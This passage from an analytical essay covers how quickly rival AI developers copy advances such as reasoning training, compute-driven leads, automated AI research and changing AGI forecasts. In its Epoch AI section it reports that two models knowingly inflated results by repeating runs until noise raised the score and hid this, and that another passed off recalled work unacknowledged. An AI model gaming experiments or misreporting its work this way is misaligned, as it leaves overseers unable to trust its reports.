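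Companies have already restricted access to strong models for other reasons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it first offered the model only to "trusted partners" (Buntz 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable to the public because of a US export-control directive. Restrictions like these make distillation harder, but rivals still knew that both models existed and roughly what they could do, which they would not know in Gwern's scenario.

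### When compute starts to separate companies

DeepSeek's success made many people doubt that computing power mattered as much as they had thought. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the reported $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's base model challenged assumptions about what frontier AI requires, and that cost and R1's low prices sent technology shares down.

Amodei argued in his essay, published on 29 January 2025, that R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when companies had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and many companies could afford $1 million. He called this a "crossover point", at which any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected it to pass quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

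The straight lines in OpenAI's launch plots for o1 help to show how this would work. If accuracy rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, a leader that spends $C_L$ is ahead of a follower that spends $C_F$ by

$$b\log_{10}\frac{C_L}{C_F}.$$

Amodei gives a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent, so $b$ is 20. Two companies that each spend $1 million are level, even if one could afford a thousand times more. If the line continues and the richer company later spends $1 billion while the other can afford only $100 million, the gap is 20 points. It stays at 20 points as long as the richer company spends ten times as much. On this account, a gap opens when spending approaches what companies can afford, and it keeps growing only if the ratio between their budgets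 keeps growing.

His estimates for DeepSeek fit this account. He judged that its base model, DeepSeek-V3, came close to US models that were seven to ten months older, whereas R1 followed o1-preview by about four months, so DeepSeek was closer to the leader in the new method than in the old one. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. He expected export controls to widen that gap.

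His prediction has come only partly true. DeepSeek took 286 days to release a model that beat the full o1, and the gap between open and closed models grew after R1. But several companies were still producing good reasoning models almost two years later. Moonshot was 133 days behind in July 2026 by one index and only 64 days behind in November by another. Distillation may have helped followers make up some of their compute disadvantage, as US agencies allege. Followers' budgets may also have grown almost as fast as the leaders', in which case the formula predicts a steady gap.

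Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so he had reasons to stress the importance of chips. His argument is also more about countries than companies. In the "unipolar" world he describes, the United States and its allies are ahead of China, but several US companies have the millions of chips required. He says AI might help build better AI and so turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Even then, compute alone would narrow the field only to a handful of developers, and any lead among them would have to come from something else.

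Automated research could make compute even more important. Once a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, its pace depends largely on how many chips it has. A leader with twice as many chips as its closest rival might move nearly twice as fast, even after the rival had copied all of its methods. The last row of the table above describes such a case, where the gap keeps growing.

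### How much one episode can show

Reasoning training may also have been easier to copy than the most important advance in a future takeoff would be. It used published algorithms, ran on ordinary language models and cost DeepSeek a few hundred thousand dollars, not counting the base model. An advance that needed a new kind of network, unusual hardware or years of specialised data might take much longer to reproduce.

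A single case rules out little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each major insight has the same unknown chance of spreading within a year, and that before the first case every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After one insight has spread quickly, the chance that the next will too is two in three, but the chance that the next five all will is only two in seven. A takeoff with five such insights would then probably include at least one that its discoverer had to itself for more than a year. The starting assumption is arbitrary, and other ideas, including the Transformer, also spread fast. Still, a takeoff may depend on whichever of several insights spreads slowest, rather than on a typical one.

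People also disagree about what a large shift would look like. A critic asked Greenblatt whether AI had developed continuously from programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 system that learned to play games by reinforcement learning, to today's language models. The critic finds it baffling to call that transition continuous, because the two kinds of system raise very different safety problems. Greenblatt replied that both are machine learning, that developers can move gradually from one to the other, and that many of the safety techniques he thinks about would work for both.

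The lag depends more on who could have followed such a shift than on whether it was gradual. A company with good language models already had most of what it needed for reasoning training. If the next approach makes little use of language models, today's followers will lack that advantage. But the leader's investment in language models will also be worth less, so the company that pulls ahead may not be one of today's leaders.

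### Whether AI researchers would shorten the lag

Followers would also have AI researchers, which might work out the leader's methods much faster than people can. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gives some idea of how close current models are to this. Epoch AI looked for a recent training method that the models had never seen and tested whether the models could invent something equally good.

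They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues published in January 2026. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model only one score per attempt. Many tasks also produce written feedback, such as an error message that explains why a program failed, and SDPO lets the model use that feedback to teach itself from its mistakes. It is a useful refinement of the method behind reasoning models, but a much smaller advance than the method itself.

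Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access. Each model had to propose a better method, program it, run experiments and analyse the results. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part of the method that counted achieved 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods that Sol could see. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

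Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they did so knowingly. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. A company that relied on such researchers would need people to check every claim, which would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

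Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are better evidence about copying than about invention. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Poor results from small experiments had similarly put off human researchers before o1.

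One method and a handful of runs are not much evidence, and 3,000 chip-hours is about 2 per cent of what DeepSeek reported for R1. The models also had less information than a real follower, which would usually know what the leader's new model could do and could ask its own staff for advice. But the results suggest that in autumn 2026, AI could not yet reduce a lag of months to days by itself, or give a leader the tenfold speed-up in the calculation above.

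Other evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming able to improve known methods before they can find new ones. In an August 2026 test of autonomous research, Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the best results used ingredients similar to published ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol do the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. The same article cites Anthropic as saying that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, while people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

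If AI speeds up only the incremental work, the wait for large ideas soon limits the pace. Suppose incremental work takes half the time needed for each advance and AI does it ten times faster. Each advance then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would be spent waiting for large ideas, and a company that found one could put it to use quickly. Followers could refine the idea just as quickly once they had it, so secrecy would matter more than it does now.

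Prime Intellect also found that models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, ran them and interpreted noisy results. A follower whose own model is a few months behind might therefore get a much smaller speed-up than the leader. This difference would shrink if the leader sold access to its best model instead of keeping it private.

### How forecasts moved

Many people changed their expectations because of reasoning models, then changed them back within a year. Forecasters mostly revised when they expected powerful AI, which is separate from how fast takeoff would be or how many developers would share in it.

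In early 2025, after o1 and o3, leaders of AI companies spoke more confidently about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task people can. Sam Altman said that OpenAI now knew how to build it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves rapidly, appeared in the same period. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that even the scenario's writers expected AI to become superhuman at programming about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

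Optimism about rapid progress faded in the second half of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Wiblin attributes the change partly to disappointment about how far reasoning training generalised. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming but not at errands such as booking a flight. Gwern had doubted in January 2025 that skill at coding would make a model exceptionally good at booking plane tickets. Wiblin also thought that more than two thirds of the improvement had come from letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every question.

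Modellers also lowered their estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The group made this change in significant part because it expected smaller gains in research speed before that point. For the lead calculation, this implies that the leader's speed would stay closer to normal for longer.

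Forecasts shortened again within months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By July 2026, Wiblin had shortened his forecast for AGI by about a year, mainly because useful AI agents and large revenues had arrived sooner than he expected. He also withdrew much of his argument about cost after Redwood Research found that AI cost only about 3 per cent as much as a person for the tasks it completed, even as those tasks grew longer.

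Wiblin and the AI Futures Project don't cite how quickly rivals copied o1 as a reason for these revisions. In March 2026 Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, wrote that "there could be a relatively fast takeoff starting very soon", because existing trends no longer gave strong reasons to rule it out.
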